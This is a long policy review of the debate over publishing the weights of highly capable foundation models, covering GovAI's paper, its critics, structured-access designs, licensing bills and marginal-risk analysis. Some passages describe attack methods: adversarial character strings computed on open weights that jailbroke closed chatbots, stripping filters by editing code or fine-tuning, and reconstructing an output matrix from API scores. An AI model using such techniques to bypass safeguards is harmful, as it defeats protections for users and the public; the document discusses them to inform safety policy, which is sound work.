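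The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) made the most detailed attack on this premise in *Propaganda or science*, which followed up all the citations on biological weapons in the Centre's paper that 1a3orn could find. 1a3orn applied two tests: a model must supply information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. If the hard part is growing a pathogen in quantity, for instance, a model that teaches biology better may make little difference.

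By these tests, 1a3orn found no good evidence in any of the citations. In one much-cited experiment, students without scientific training used chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic, but no comparison group tried the same task with a search engine. Another cited paper said the risks were still largely speculative. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's statement the best of the evidence, but the company had not published the data behind it.

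This criticism fits the evidence of 2023, but it does not refute the premise, which concerns later models. Expert opinion also changed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review, still found the field's studies to be at an early stage and often speculative. By April 2025, however, OpenAI had reversed its earlier assessment, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That was within the period Anthropic had suggested, although the judgement again came from a company assessing its own models. It is a separate question how much of the danger is marginal risk, meaning the risk that published weights add to what hosted models already allow.

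### Attackers, defenders and the comparison with software

Supporters of open models often point to open-source software, where anyone can read the code. Many people look for flaws, and defenders usually gain more than attackers. Whether this also holds for AI depends on the offence–defence balance, the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Seger and colleagues take their analysis from a 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, which lists the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The table applies four of these factors.

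| Question | Ordinary software | Highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have found the weakness anyway? | Often, because software flaws are easy to find | Less often, because the weights reveal attacks that are hard to discover from outside |
| Can more people help with a solution? | Yes, many can | Yes, but the research takes much time and money |
| Does a fix work? | A patch usually removes the flaw | Fixes are often partial, and the cause may be unknown |
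| Does the fix reach users? | Automatic updates can deliver it | Each holder of a copy decides whether to update |

The remaining factor is whether each side can use what it receives. The authors expect this to become easier for attackers, since more people are learning to adapt models and running one costs little. They estimate that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million training the largest Llama 2 model. Anyone could then run it on rented processors for about $4 an hour.

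From this analysis they give four reasons why publication would favour attackers.

The first reason is that people with the weights can disable safeguards and add dangerous abilities. A user could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter, for example, by deleting a single line of code. Adding a new ability by fine-tuning is harder, because it takes suitable data and some skill. This reason has held up well, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still described the technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature.

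Publishing a model's weights also helps attackers find weaknesses they would not otherwise have found, and these can include weaknesses in other models. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. The strings also worked against GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were private.

The example also supports the case for open release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists this work among the research that open models made possible. The companies' hosted products already had the weakness, and outside researchers found it because they had weights to study.

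The third reason is that defenders' research is slow and rarely produces a complete fix. A developer may not know which part of a model causes a failure, and it may be impossible to remove every bias from the training data. The fourth is that fixes do not reliably reach the many products built on a published model. Even users who mean no harm may refuse a safety update because it often removes an ability, such as producing nude art, whereas a software patch normally helps the person who installs it.

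The paper overstates the contrast between models and software. It says in one place that automatic updates spread software patches easily, but in another that downstream developers and users usually fail to install patches. Missed patches are therefore a problem for software too, though the problem may be worse for models.

Kapoor and colleagues think defenders can benefit more than this account allows. Language models can extend the tools that security teams use to search programs for flaws, and defenders usually have better access to the systems they protect. They assume that defenders will invest in the tools and keep their better access. Their argument is also specific to software security, so it does not apply to biological weapons, the other harm that most worries Seger and colleagues.

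Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, point out another weakness in the software comparison. Open-source programmers can rebuild a program from its source code, send improvements back to the project, or start an independent version. Someone who has only a model's weights can fine-tune it but cannot retrain it from the original data. Outsiders can therefore find many flaws in Llama but cannot correct their cause. Nobel and colleagues add that the same limit may make an open-weight model somewhat harder to misuse than a fully open one.

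Seger and colleagues call their conclusion about the balance between attackers and defenders tentative, and they expect the balance to vary with the model, the use and the components released. The evidence supports little beyond that. It justifies examining each release, but it does not show that publishing every highly capable model would favour attackers.

### Outside evaluation

The paper then examines three benefits of openness and safer ways to provide each one. The first benefit is that outsiders can find bugs, biases and dangers that a developer has missed.

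For simple bugs, such as an interface that exposes private data, the paper suggests rewarding people who report them, but acknowledges that people will find fewer bugs without full access to the materials. Finding harder problems, such as an ability that appears only after fine-tuning, requires more access. Independent auditors and "red teams", who try to make a model misbehave, could test it before release, as the Alignment Research Center did with GPT-4. Approved outsiders could use a research API to fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's computers, and a few could receive the weights themselves.

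A developer could also widen hosted access in stages and watch how people use the model. If it has to keep adding safeguards between stages, that is a strong sign that an open version would be misused, because users could remove those safeguards.

The authors acknowledge the shortfalls. Developers choose their own auditors and may prefer friendly ones, and nobody has settled how to judge an auditor's skill. Recipients of weights can leak them. A developer that releases in stages may lose customers to rivals that do not. An OpenAI trial that offered $20,000 in API prizes for reports of safety failures in ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions but seemed to find little that the company's own testers had missed. The authors suggest that governments consider compulsory audits, so this substitute partly depends on regulation that did not exist at the time.

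### Faster progress

The second benefit is that more people can improve AI and put it to use. The authors divide this benefit into new applications, safety research and advances in the models' abilities.

Applications gain the most from openness, because developers can adapt a model to their product and test it thoroughly. The paper suggests two substitutes. Plugins would connect a hosted model to other services and could be reviewed before publication. Vetted firms could also download the model, with a unique fingerprint in each copy to help trace leaks. However, plugin developers cannot change the model itself, and vetting excludes unknown hobbyists.

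Safety researchers need different levels of access for different work. Measuring a model's answers may need only an ordinary API, while studying its internal workings needs nearly full access. "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" suggests, however, that the methods of 2023 could not yet be used to study the internal workings of the largest models anyway. It presents research APIs as a promising option but acknowledges that suitable ones did not fully exist. It also describes a problem it calls "independence by permission", in which academics may do honest work on a hosted model but the developer decides, through the access it grants, which questions they can ask. To address this, the paper proposes that an independent body allocate access, perhaps the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce.

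The authors doubt that open-sourcing models does much to advance the most sophisticated AI capabilities, because few outsiders can afford the training. They cite a projection that the computing cost of a new foundation model will rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion in coming years. They also question whether faster progress in these capabilities is a benefit, given the risks. They propose supporting safety research with large prizes for breakthroughs and a fixed share of companies' profits, though neither would give researchers access to a model.

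The paper concedes that these methods may not make up for everything lost by keeping weights private. Kapoor and colleagues describe two benefits of open weights that are especially hard to replace. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone, and a scientist who holds the weights can repeat an experiment after a company withdraws the hosted version. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) argues that the US military could similarly use open models to compare suppliers, deploy AI securely and handle unusual tasks.

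### Distributed control

The third benefit is political, because a few companies have less power over how people use AI if anyone can have the model. The authors reply that "democratising AI" can mean letting more people develop it, use it, profit from it or take part in decisions about it. Publishing weights helps most with development and least with decisions.

Publishing a model can even strengthen the company that releases it. Outside developers improve the model, and the company puts their improvements into its products and hires people who already know its tools.

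The proposed substitutes are ways of governing the companies. Assemblies of randomly chosen citizens could advise on major decisions, including whether to publish a model. A trust with a representative committee could hold a "golden share", which outvotes all other shares. Companies could accept democratically chosen oversight boards, or become public benefit corporations, which have clearer legal standing to put the public good before shareholders' returns. The authors note that this corporate form does not itself require public involvement. They also mention taxing profits and having companies promise in advance to give away very large gains.

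This is the weakest of the three sets of substitutes. An assembly can influence what a company does, but it doesn't give a small firm or a foreign university a model to run. Most of the schemes also need the consent of the companies whose power they would limit, unless a government imposes them. The think tank Chatham House has objected more broadly that the main arguments for closed AI overlook the danger of centralised control. Seger and colleagues discuss that danger at length, but the institutions meant to compensate for withheld weights would take years to build, and a developer can withhold weights immediately.

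### The conclusion and the first four recommendations

Even if all three premises hold, they support a conclusion about only some models. The paper's wording is stronger in the first recommendation, where some models "will be" too risky to publish, than in the abstract, where the risks of publishing some models "may" outweigh the benefits.

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" recommends that developers and governments recognise that some models are too risky to open-source, at least at first. These models could become safe to open-source later, as society becomes more resilient and defences improve, but the paper does not say who would decide this or on what evidence. It asks developers to consider other release methods as the default only when they have found that a model poses significant threats that its benefits do not outweigh. This is narrower than making structured access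 the default for all the most capable models.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reverse the burden of proof. They would open an advanced model only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be controlled.

The paper's second recommendation is a rigorous risk assessment before a model is published, in which testers can fine-tune the model themselves. The paper suggests borrowing from the nuclear industry, which combines fixed safety checks with estimates of the probability of accidents. It argues that if safeguards are easy to remove, it is often better for the model never to have the ability they restrict. After users disabled Stable Diffusion's first filter, its maker removed inappropriate images from the training data for later versions. Estimating risk from test results remained difficult enough that GovAI published a separate report on it, Righetti's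 *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025).

Under the third recommendation, a developer should work out why it wants to publish a model and then see whether staged release, research access or democratic oversight would serve the same purpose at less risk.

The fourth recommendation is to set detailed standards for which parts of a model to release. What people can do with a model depends on which of its weights, training code and data are released, so a rule about "open" models in general could forbid too much or too little. The authors want open-source communities to help write the standards. They also note that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had generally not published their most advanced models. Almost two years later, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights.

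### How far the fifth recommendation goes

The fifth recommendation is that governments oversee open models and enforce safety measures "when stakes are sufficiently high". The authors expect that some developers will not assess risks properly unless required to, and they discuss two ways to impose that requirement.

One option discussed in "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" is to hold developers liable for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen, or avoided by taking due care. Existing US law covers negligence, defective products and abnormally dangerous activities, though the paper suggests legislators may need to add new duties. It also acknowledges that it may be hard to prove that a model caused the harm, especially when a criminal has acted in between, and that a court can award damages only after the event. As a precedent, a footnote cites a federal ruling in New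 York that gun makers had a duty to keep their products away from likely criminals. The precedent is poor, because New York's highest court rejected that duty in the same litigation in 2001.

The other is regulation. Before deployment, a government could require risk assessments, reports of dangerous capabilities and access for its auditors. It could also set the conditions under which developers may publish a model. It could enforce these rules in advance through licensing, which *Frontier AI Regulation* had described, or afterwards through fines and other penalties. The authors point out that only regulation can enforce compliance before publication. Because publication is irreversible, this is a strong reason to prefer regulation to liability for the worst risks, but they regard the two as complements.

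The paper does not set out a legislative design. It names no compute threshold, test score or probability of harm above which publication would need permission. The death and dollar figures in the footnote illustrate extreme harm and are not a legal trigger. The paper also does not specify which agency would decide, how large the fines would be or how a refusal would end. The authors say the right mix of policies depends too much on context for them to recommend more, and they ask for further work on costs and legal feasibility. They warn that companies could use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over open competitors.

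A legislator could therefore cite the paper in support of a licence to publish, but would have to find every operative number elsewhere.

### Critics and defenders

Readers disagreed about how far the paper's proposals went. 1a3orn called the paper an argument for banning powerful open language models. Commenters on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, replied that it proposed no ban on existing models and quoted the footnote that says so. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but objected that the paper switches between the two, since its factual claims are about models that may be far off while its policy advice is to start soon. One of the paper's co-authors conceded that the criticisms of the biological literature and of how strongly the paper had presented its case were valid.

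1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI and several of the groups whose work the paper cites, and suspected that the research was never likely to find open models safe. A commenter from SecureBio, one of the funded groups, offered another explanation: biosecurity researchers often have evidence that they think is too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws based on secret evidence must make sure the evidence they do show is above reproach. That seems like the right standard for a public law, and the biological evidence cited in 2023 did not meet it.

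Kapoor and colleagues similarly judged the paper's analysis of cyberattacks to be incomplete. They found that it lacked three of the six steps they expect in an analysis of misuse: the existing level of risk, evidence that open models add to it, and a statement of assumptions. They stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. In fairness to the paper, they assessed only one of the many harms it covers briefly.

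Other academics used the paper as a summary of the debate. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, adopted its definition of open-source models and repeated its arguments on both sides. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (2024) argued for responsible open-sourcing in the near and medium term. Seger and colleagues also regard publishing models as valuable in most cases, and the two papers differ mainly over how soon the exceptions will arrive.

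Elizabeth Seger, the lead author, later co-wrote *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024) with Irene Solaiman and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. It reported that the ideological conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was receding. The conflict has not disappeared, however. *Model Panic*, published since then by R Street, another US think tank, called the instinct to treat open development as inherently risky "completely backwards".

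## Other designs for tiered access, October 2023 to 2024

Seger and colleagues had argued for withholding some models but left open who should get what access instead. Five documents published over the next seven months added detail. Three contain advice or analysis: the Partnership on AI's guidance for developers, a paper on what outside researchers need, and a study of how risk changes with access. The other two propose laws. Gladstone AI, a small AI safety company, wrote a plan for the US government, and the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, drafted a bill.

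### Advice to developers

In October 2023 the Partnership on AI (2023) published draft guidance written with people from Meta, Microsoft, universities and civil society. For frontier models, it recommends staged release and restricted access "until adequate safeguards are demonstrated". The guidance is voluntary, so each developer judges for itself when its safeguards are adequate.

A later checklist, the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), lists signs of a frontier model, including parameters or computing resources "beyond current standards", self-learning abilities that exceed those of current systems, and the ability to act directly in the real world. It gives no numerical thresholds for these signs, and current standards keep rising, which is why Seger and colleagues had avoided the word "frontier".

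In the checklist, restricted access means hosted access with limits on use, without "direct possession of the model". The checklist is one of three. The second covers frontier models that stay closed, and the third, written by the Partnership on AI, covers open access to "advanced" models, a category below the frontier. None of them covers publishing a frontier model's weights. The default need not be permanent, however, since the Partnership on AI tells developers with phased rollouts to return to the guidance as their plans progress.

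Brammer's study for the Institute for Security and Technology, published that December, examines how risk changes at each step towards openness. Her seven levels run from 0 (fully closed) through a published paper, two kinds of API and two kinds of download to 6 (fully open). Brammer surveyed and interviewed people from AI companies, think tanks and universities, and a working group debated the results over six months. It concluded that four risks grow as access widens:

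- malicious use
- failure to comply with rules
- removal of human oversight
- abilities that the developer did not foresee

A fifth risk was that developers would cut corners to keep up with rivals. The group expected this risk to grow at the most open levels in a winner-take-all market. The risk of reinforcing social bias went up and down along the scale.

Brammer acknowledges that these findings rest partly on expert judgement because data were scarce. They show whether each risk rises or falls, but a developer also needs to know by how much, and whether the benefits of the next level outweigh its risks. The study does not identify a level at which a developer should stop.

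### What outside researchers need

*Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposes "minimal sufficient access" to models whose weights stay private, meaning that researchers get only as much access as their study requires. It distinguishes several kinds of access: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internal workings and modifying them.

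Many studies need only a model's outputs. To measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, or whether it gives men and women different medical advice, a researcher sends prompts and counts the answers. An ordinary API is enough, as long as the company does not change the model during the study or close the researcher's account for sending dangerous prompts. Other studies also need the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, for example to check whether answers assigned a probability of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time.

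Even this reveals a little about the weights. In the last step of most language models, the program calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary:

s = W h

Here h is a list of d numbers that represents the text so far, and W is a matrix of weights with one row for each token. Every list of scores is a combination of the same d columns of W. Someone who collects slightly more than d complete lists can therefore work out d and reconstruct W up to a change of coordinates. In Llama 3.1 405B, d is 16,384 and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so W holds about 2.1 billion weights, or half a per cent of the model. A provider can make the reconstruction harder by returning only the few highest scores.

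Fine-tuning is necessary to find out how easily someone could strip a model's safeguards, or whether a little training would bring out an ability that ordinary prompts do not. A provider can fine-tune a hosted copy and let the researcher query it. The altered copy may be dangerous, so the provider has reason to vet the researcher and delete the copy afterwards. Commercial fine-tuning services are a poor substitute because they often screen out the harmful examples this research needs.

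Research on a model's internal workings uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Unlike the weights, activations change with every prompt. A researcher might train a simple classifier to recognise from the activations when a conversation turns to making pathogens. To test whether a pattern of activations causes some behaviour, the researcher has to alter the pattern while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

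An interface could support both kinds of work. The researcher would send a prompt, a list of layers to record and any changes to make, and the provider's server would run the model and return the recorded numbers. The amount of data is a practical difficulty. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces

126 × 16,384 × 1,000 ≈ 2.1 billion numbers

if the server records one list per layer for each token. That is about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per number. It is often easier to send the analysis program to the server and get back only the result, as Shevlane had suggested, though the provider must then check that the program does not copy the weights. Studies of the weights themselves, or of how a model changed during training, are the hardest to serve this way.

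### Who chooses the researchers

Even with a good interface, the company still chooses its own critics and can withdraw their access after an embarrassing result. Seger and colleagues called this "independence by permission". Access for outsiders remains "fragmented and largely dependent on private companies", according to *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of a meeting that RUSI, a British defence think tank, held with about 40 specialists.

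Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) proposes that companies adopt a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research done in good faith, and offer fast appeals to researchers whose accounts they suspend. Researchers who try to make a model misbehave may be breaking the provider's terms of use, and so risk losing their accounts or being sued. Mozilla also asks for stable, clearly labelled versions of models, so that others can repeat a study.

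The second remedy is to have an independent body decide who gets access, which Seger and colleagues had also suggested. Mozilla asks policymakers to create an "independently mediated" access programme. The EU's Digital Services Act already works this way for data from large online platforms, with national regulators approving the researchers. For AI models, the mediator would need legal power over developers, since otherwise a company could still refuse a researcher the mediator had approved.

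An independent body would still have to turn some people away. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, cites security and privacy risks as reasons to vet researchers and monitor what they do. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends time-limited access and a matrix for weighing the security risks of each kind of access. These precautions are sensible, but they also give a reluctant company a respectable reason to refuse access, so it matters who applies them.

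### Two proposals for licensing

Gladstone AI's plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), became public in March 2024. TIME reported that the State Department had commissioned it in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract. According to the title page, the views in it are not the department's. The plan calls for emergency safeguards first, then a law creating a "regulatory agency with rulemaking and licensing powers" and establishing civil and criminal liability, and finally an international regime.

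Harris and colleagues base their thresholds on "AI breakout timelines", the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that matches the best existing one. Limits on chips and large training runs lengthen that time. Their example regime aims to make training an equivalent of GPT-4 take at least 18 months under worst-case assumptions. Such a regime would not work for a model whose weights were published, because people could download it instead of training their own.

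Press accounts differ on what the plan would do about open weights. According to TIME, the plan recommends that authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail for violators. The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models* calls this a "recommendation to ban". The plan's executive summary contains no such ban, although it describes the AI supply chain as "especially prone to proliferation", particularly where models are openly available.

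The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) that the proposed rules sort models into four tiers, with boundaries in one example at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The plan treats a leak of weights from the third tier as "an irreversible event" that could threaten national security. Mowshowitz reasonably infers that a developer could not publish those weights either. The fourth tier, for models considered too dangerous to develop at all, would have included GPT-4, which outsiders estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

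Mowshowitz thought these numbers far too low. Harris, the plan's lead author, replied that they were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", and that the agency would set its own. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat them as a proposal anyway. If the numbers were only examples, the plan leaves open whether the law would have banned models that were already on sale or only much larger ones.

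The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act*, a bill released in April 2024, turns part of this plan into statutory language. It corresponds to the plan's section on licensing and liability, though the group did not endorse everything in the plan. The bill would create an agency called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, the name Gladstone AI had used for its own proposed agency. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024) goes through the bill clause by clause.

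The bill, too, has four tiers, but only the boundary between the lowest two depends on training compute. A model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP starts as "low-concern" and faces no restrictions. A model trained with more compute is "medium-concern", and its developer must register the training plan and test the model every month. A model becomes "high-concern" if it has "at least one capability that could pose major security risks", or if it is at or very near the frontier. The agency would define a fourth, higher tier later.

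A high-concern model would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of its weights and its deployment. A deployment permit would cover one version of the model and a specific set of users, so it could allow hospitals to use a model that the public could not. A panel of three judges, picked at random from the agency's judges, would rule within 60 days, and an applicant could appeal within the agency and then to the courts.

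The bill requires the panel to weigh both the benefits of open-source models and the risk that nobody can withdraw them, and forbids it from rejecting them automatically. Mowshowitz thinks this clause can make little difference. The criteria for deployment include tracing how people use the model, keeping later changes from making it more dangerous, and shutting it down if necessary. By his count, a model with published weights fails five of the eight criteria. The criteria for weights are just as hard to meet, since they include preventing theft and limiting access to people with permits.

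Training a model after being refused a permit, or knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, would be a felony carrying 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without having applied for a permit would be a misdemeanour carrying six months to a year in prison. Mowshowitz objects that the lighter penalty rewards people for not applying. Developers would be liable for damage even if they had taken care, and open-source release would be no defence.

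Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the scheme an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", a term for requiring official permission before publication. Mowshowitz dismissed this as a reflex, but that does not answer the objection. Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's structure, but worried that a panel could consider an applicant's "reputation" and so favour established companies. The draft had no sponsors in Congress when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on LessWrong. The Center for AI Policy published a successor, the Responsible AI Act, in 2025.

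### The designs compared

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Access for each group | Weights | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Signs of a frontier model, without numbers | The developer | Limited hosted use for customers, widening in stages | Private until safeguards are adequate | Advice |
| Bucknall and Trager | A research need | Depends on who runs the access scheme | Researchers get the least access their study needs | Stay with the developer | Advice |
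| Brammer | None | Nobody specified | Compares seven levels | Private at levels 0–3, shared at 4–6 | Analysis |
| Harris and colleagues | Compute, with thresholds for the agency to set | A new federal agency | Depends on the licence | Guarded in the licensed tier; a ban on publication to be considered | Proposed law with civil and criminal penalties |
| Center for AI Policy | 10^24 FLOP for registration; dangerous or frontier abilities for permits | Three-judge panels in a new agency | Users covered by the deployment permit | Permit needed to hold them; publication very unlikely | Proposed law with up to 25 years in prison |

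Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about five times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. In a safety test, the model gives a novice substantial help towards making a biological weapon. Filters on the hosted version block most of this help. Every design that sets rules for release would keep this model's weights private, at least for now, but the designs differ on who could use it.

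Under the Partnership on AI's guidance, a developer would offer hosted access to a small group and watch for misuse, then widen access if the filters worked or keep the model closed if they did not. The guidance sets no penalty for a developer that ignores it and publishes the weights. According to Brammer's study, the risk of malicious use rises with each step towards making a model downloadable, but the study does not identify the point at which a developer should stop.

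Bucknall and Trager's approach concerns the researchers who examine the failed test. Biosecurity specialists might query a version without filters, a second group might fine-tune a copy to see how much worse the result could get, and a third might use the model's activations to build a better detector of dangerous requests. Each group would work on the developer's computers. Whether the public could use the model is a separate decision.

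Under the Gladstone plan's example thresholds, the developer could not legally have trained the model, so nobody would have run the test. Mowshowitz suggested starting the licensed tier at about 10^26 FLOP and the ban no lower than 10^27. Under his thresholds, the developer could train the model with a licence and would have to guard its weights. The plan leaves the thresholds to a future agency, whose choice would determine whether the model is banned or allowed under supervision.

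Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, the developer would have registered before training. The failed test would put the model in the high-concern tier, if its size had not already. A panel might then refuse access to the public but let vaccine laboratories use a hosted version, provided the developer bought insurance and admitted outside auditors. The agency could also move the model to the highest tier. When setting deployment rules for that tier, the agency would have to consider whether a system is "inherently unable" to assist with weapons of mass destruction. This model has already given such assistance, so even the laboratories would probably lose access.

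## The dispute over how much risk published weights add

The designs for tiered access all assume that publishing a dangerous model's weights makes serious harm more likely. Critics replied that hardly anyone had measured this increase or made clear what they were comparing it with. They call the increase marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing weights adds to the risk already posed by closed models and existing tools.

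### Mozilla's statement and the Stanford–Princeton brief

In October 2023 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter in defence of open models, which 1,821 people signed. The signatories concede that people can abuse openly available models, but argue that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They call the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, and France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot.

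The letter is a statement of principle and contains no evidence about any particular harm. Its main claim, that scrutiny makes technology safer, is based on experience with earlier technology, but Seger and colleagues had argued the month before that AI models differ from software in this respect. The signatories also admitted that they disagreed about how developers should release open models.

Two months later, ten researchers, mostly at Stanford and Princeton, made a testable argument in a brief for Stanford HAI. They compared open models with closed ones and with older technology such as search engines, one type of misuse at a time. For most types they found little evidence that open models added risk, but they stressed that this did not show the risk was zero.

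Some researchers doubt that published weights add much risk, largely because they think the hardest steps of a crime come after the ones a model helps with. Someone running a disinformation campaign can already write false stories but has trouble reaching an audience, and social media platforms control that step. A phishing email does its damage through the malware that comes with it, which mail filters and browsers can stop no matter who wrote the text. An attacker who wants a biological weapon can find the supposedly dangerous information on Wikipedia but still needs a laboratory, equipment and practical skill. The researchers therefore suggest that rules may work better at these later steps, for example by having companies that sell DNA check their customers.

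They found stronger evidence against open models in one area, sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. Open image generators had made these images much easier to produce, and the safeguards on closed generators worked comparatively well. The case was less certain for voice-cloning scams because nobody knew whether they worked better than ordinary scams, though a closed provider can at least require a credit card and trace a recording to a customer.

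The argument that published weights add little risk because laboratory work is the hardest step holds only as long as that work stays hard. A model that can explain from a photograph why an experiment failed might make the work easier, unlike one that only repeats Wikipedia.

### The six-step framework

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues, a larger group that included most of the people who wrote the brief, turned the comparison into a six-step procedure. They adapted it from threat modelling, a computer security method. The US government later used the idea of marginal risk in its review of open weights. The table applies the steps to one of the group's two worked examples, sexual images made from pictures of a real person without their consent.

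| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Altered sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of the harm occurs without open models | A lot: people have long used Photoshop, and one bot on the Telegram app made over 100,000 such images |
| 3. Existing defences | How society limits the harm now | Little can stop the software from spreading, but platforms can remove the images |
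| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | Users can tune a model to depict a specific person, non-experts can then use it, and guardrails are easy to get around |
| 5. New defences | Whether society could absorb the added risk | Recalling the models is not feasible because they run on laptops and phones; acting against specially tuned versions is |
| 6. Assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | People will go on misusing models already published, and small or encrypted platforms will escape moderation |

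Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here, and they cite real victims. The framework therefore does not always favour openness, though its critics sometimes suspect that it does.

By contrast, they judged the marginal risk to be low in their other example, automated searching for flaws in software, assuming defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Attackers already had free tools, and a closed provider would struggle to distinguish an attacker's request from a defender's, since both want to find flaws. Kapoor and colleagues also knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this. When they checked seven published studies, each on a different type of misuse, against the six steps, they found six of the studies incomplete.

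"Marginal risk" can refer to two different comparisons, and people in this debate often mix them up. Let A be the risk of some attack when nobody has an advanced model, B the risk when people can use a hosted model, and C the risk when they can download its weights. Then

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

The risk from publishing a model's weights has two parts. The first is the risk that hosted access also creates, which would remain under structured access. The second is the added risk that a ban on publication could remove. An experiment that compares a chatbot with a search engine does not measure the second part.

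Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that publishing a model's weights adds much more risk than hosting it, because the safeguards on hosted models fail too. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, for example, which can weaken its refusals. The more misuse hosted safeguards prevent, the larger the share of a model's danger that comes from publication. If they stop almost nobody, publishing even a dangerous model may add little risk.

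Even a complete analysis using Kapoor and colleagues' framework would not settle whether to publish a model, because the framework has no method for weighing risks against benefits and covers only misuses that someone has already thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also left out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control.

### Later models, moving baselines and the cost of waiting

A low marginal risk for the models of 2023 is weak evidence about the risk from those of 2026. Seger and colleagues based their case on future models, and Kapoor and colleagues also expect the risk to change as models and defences improve. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do before the evidence is available. Kapoor and colleagues would consider further restrictions once research showed a significant marginal risk, whereas Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish.

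The baseline also moves if developers compare each new open model with the open models already available, so every release can look like a small step. If each release made some attack 5 per cent more likely than the last did, the attack would be about twice as likely after 14 releases and more than eleven times as likely after 50, even though no single release raised the likelihood by more than 5 per cent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this way of judging open releases "a slippery slope".

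The danger is greater when companies do not state clearly which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review of companies' safety policies found them inconsistent on this point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that some developers use human performance as the baseline, which makes their results hard to compare.

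OpenAI assessed the added risk of gpt-oss, whose weights it published in 2025, by comparing it with existing AI models. Before the release, the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker with the weights might. According to a summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the altered model did not outperform o3, a closed OpenAI model, and did not substantially extend what open models could already do. The test is unusually relevant to publishing weights because it covers what a user could do after removing the safeguards. But the comparison with open models depends on what other developers had already published, and it does not show how far open models as a group had raised the risk since 2023.

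GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls assessing marginal risk sensible in general, but criticises policies that let a company weaken its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The company may misjudge its competitor's model. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, even if other companies offer the same thing. If a single careless developer weakens its safeguards, many others could weaken theirs at once.

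An invented example from the forum LessWrong shows how a small marginal risk can go with an enormous total. In the discussion of a post called *marginal risk is bs*, a commenter imagines three developers, each with an 80 per cent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. Whoever gets there first has a 10 per cent chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is

(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 ≈ 89 per cent

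With two developers it is about 86 per cent. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, and could truthfully call its contribution small.

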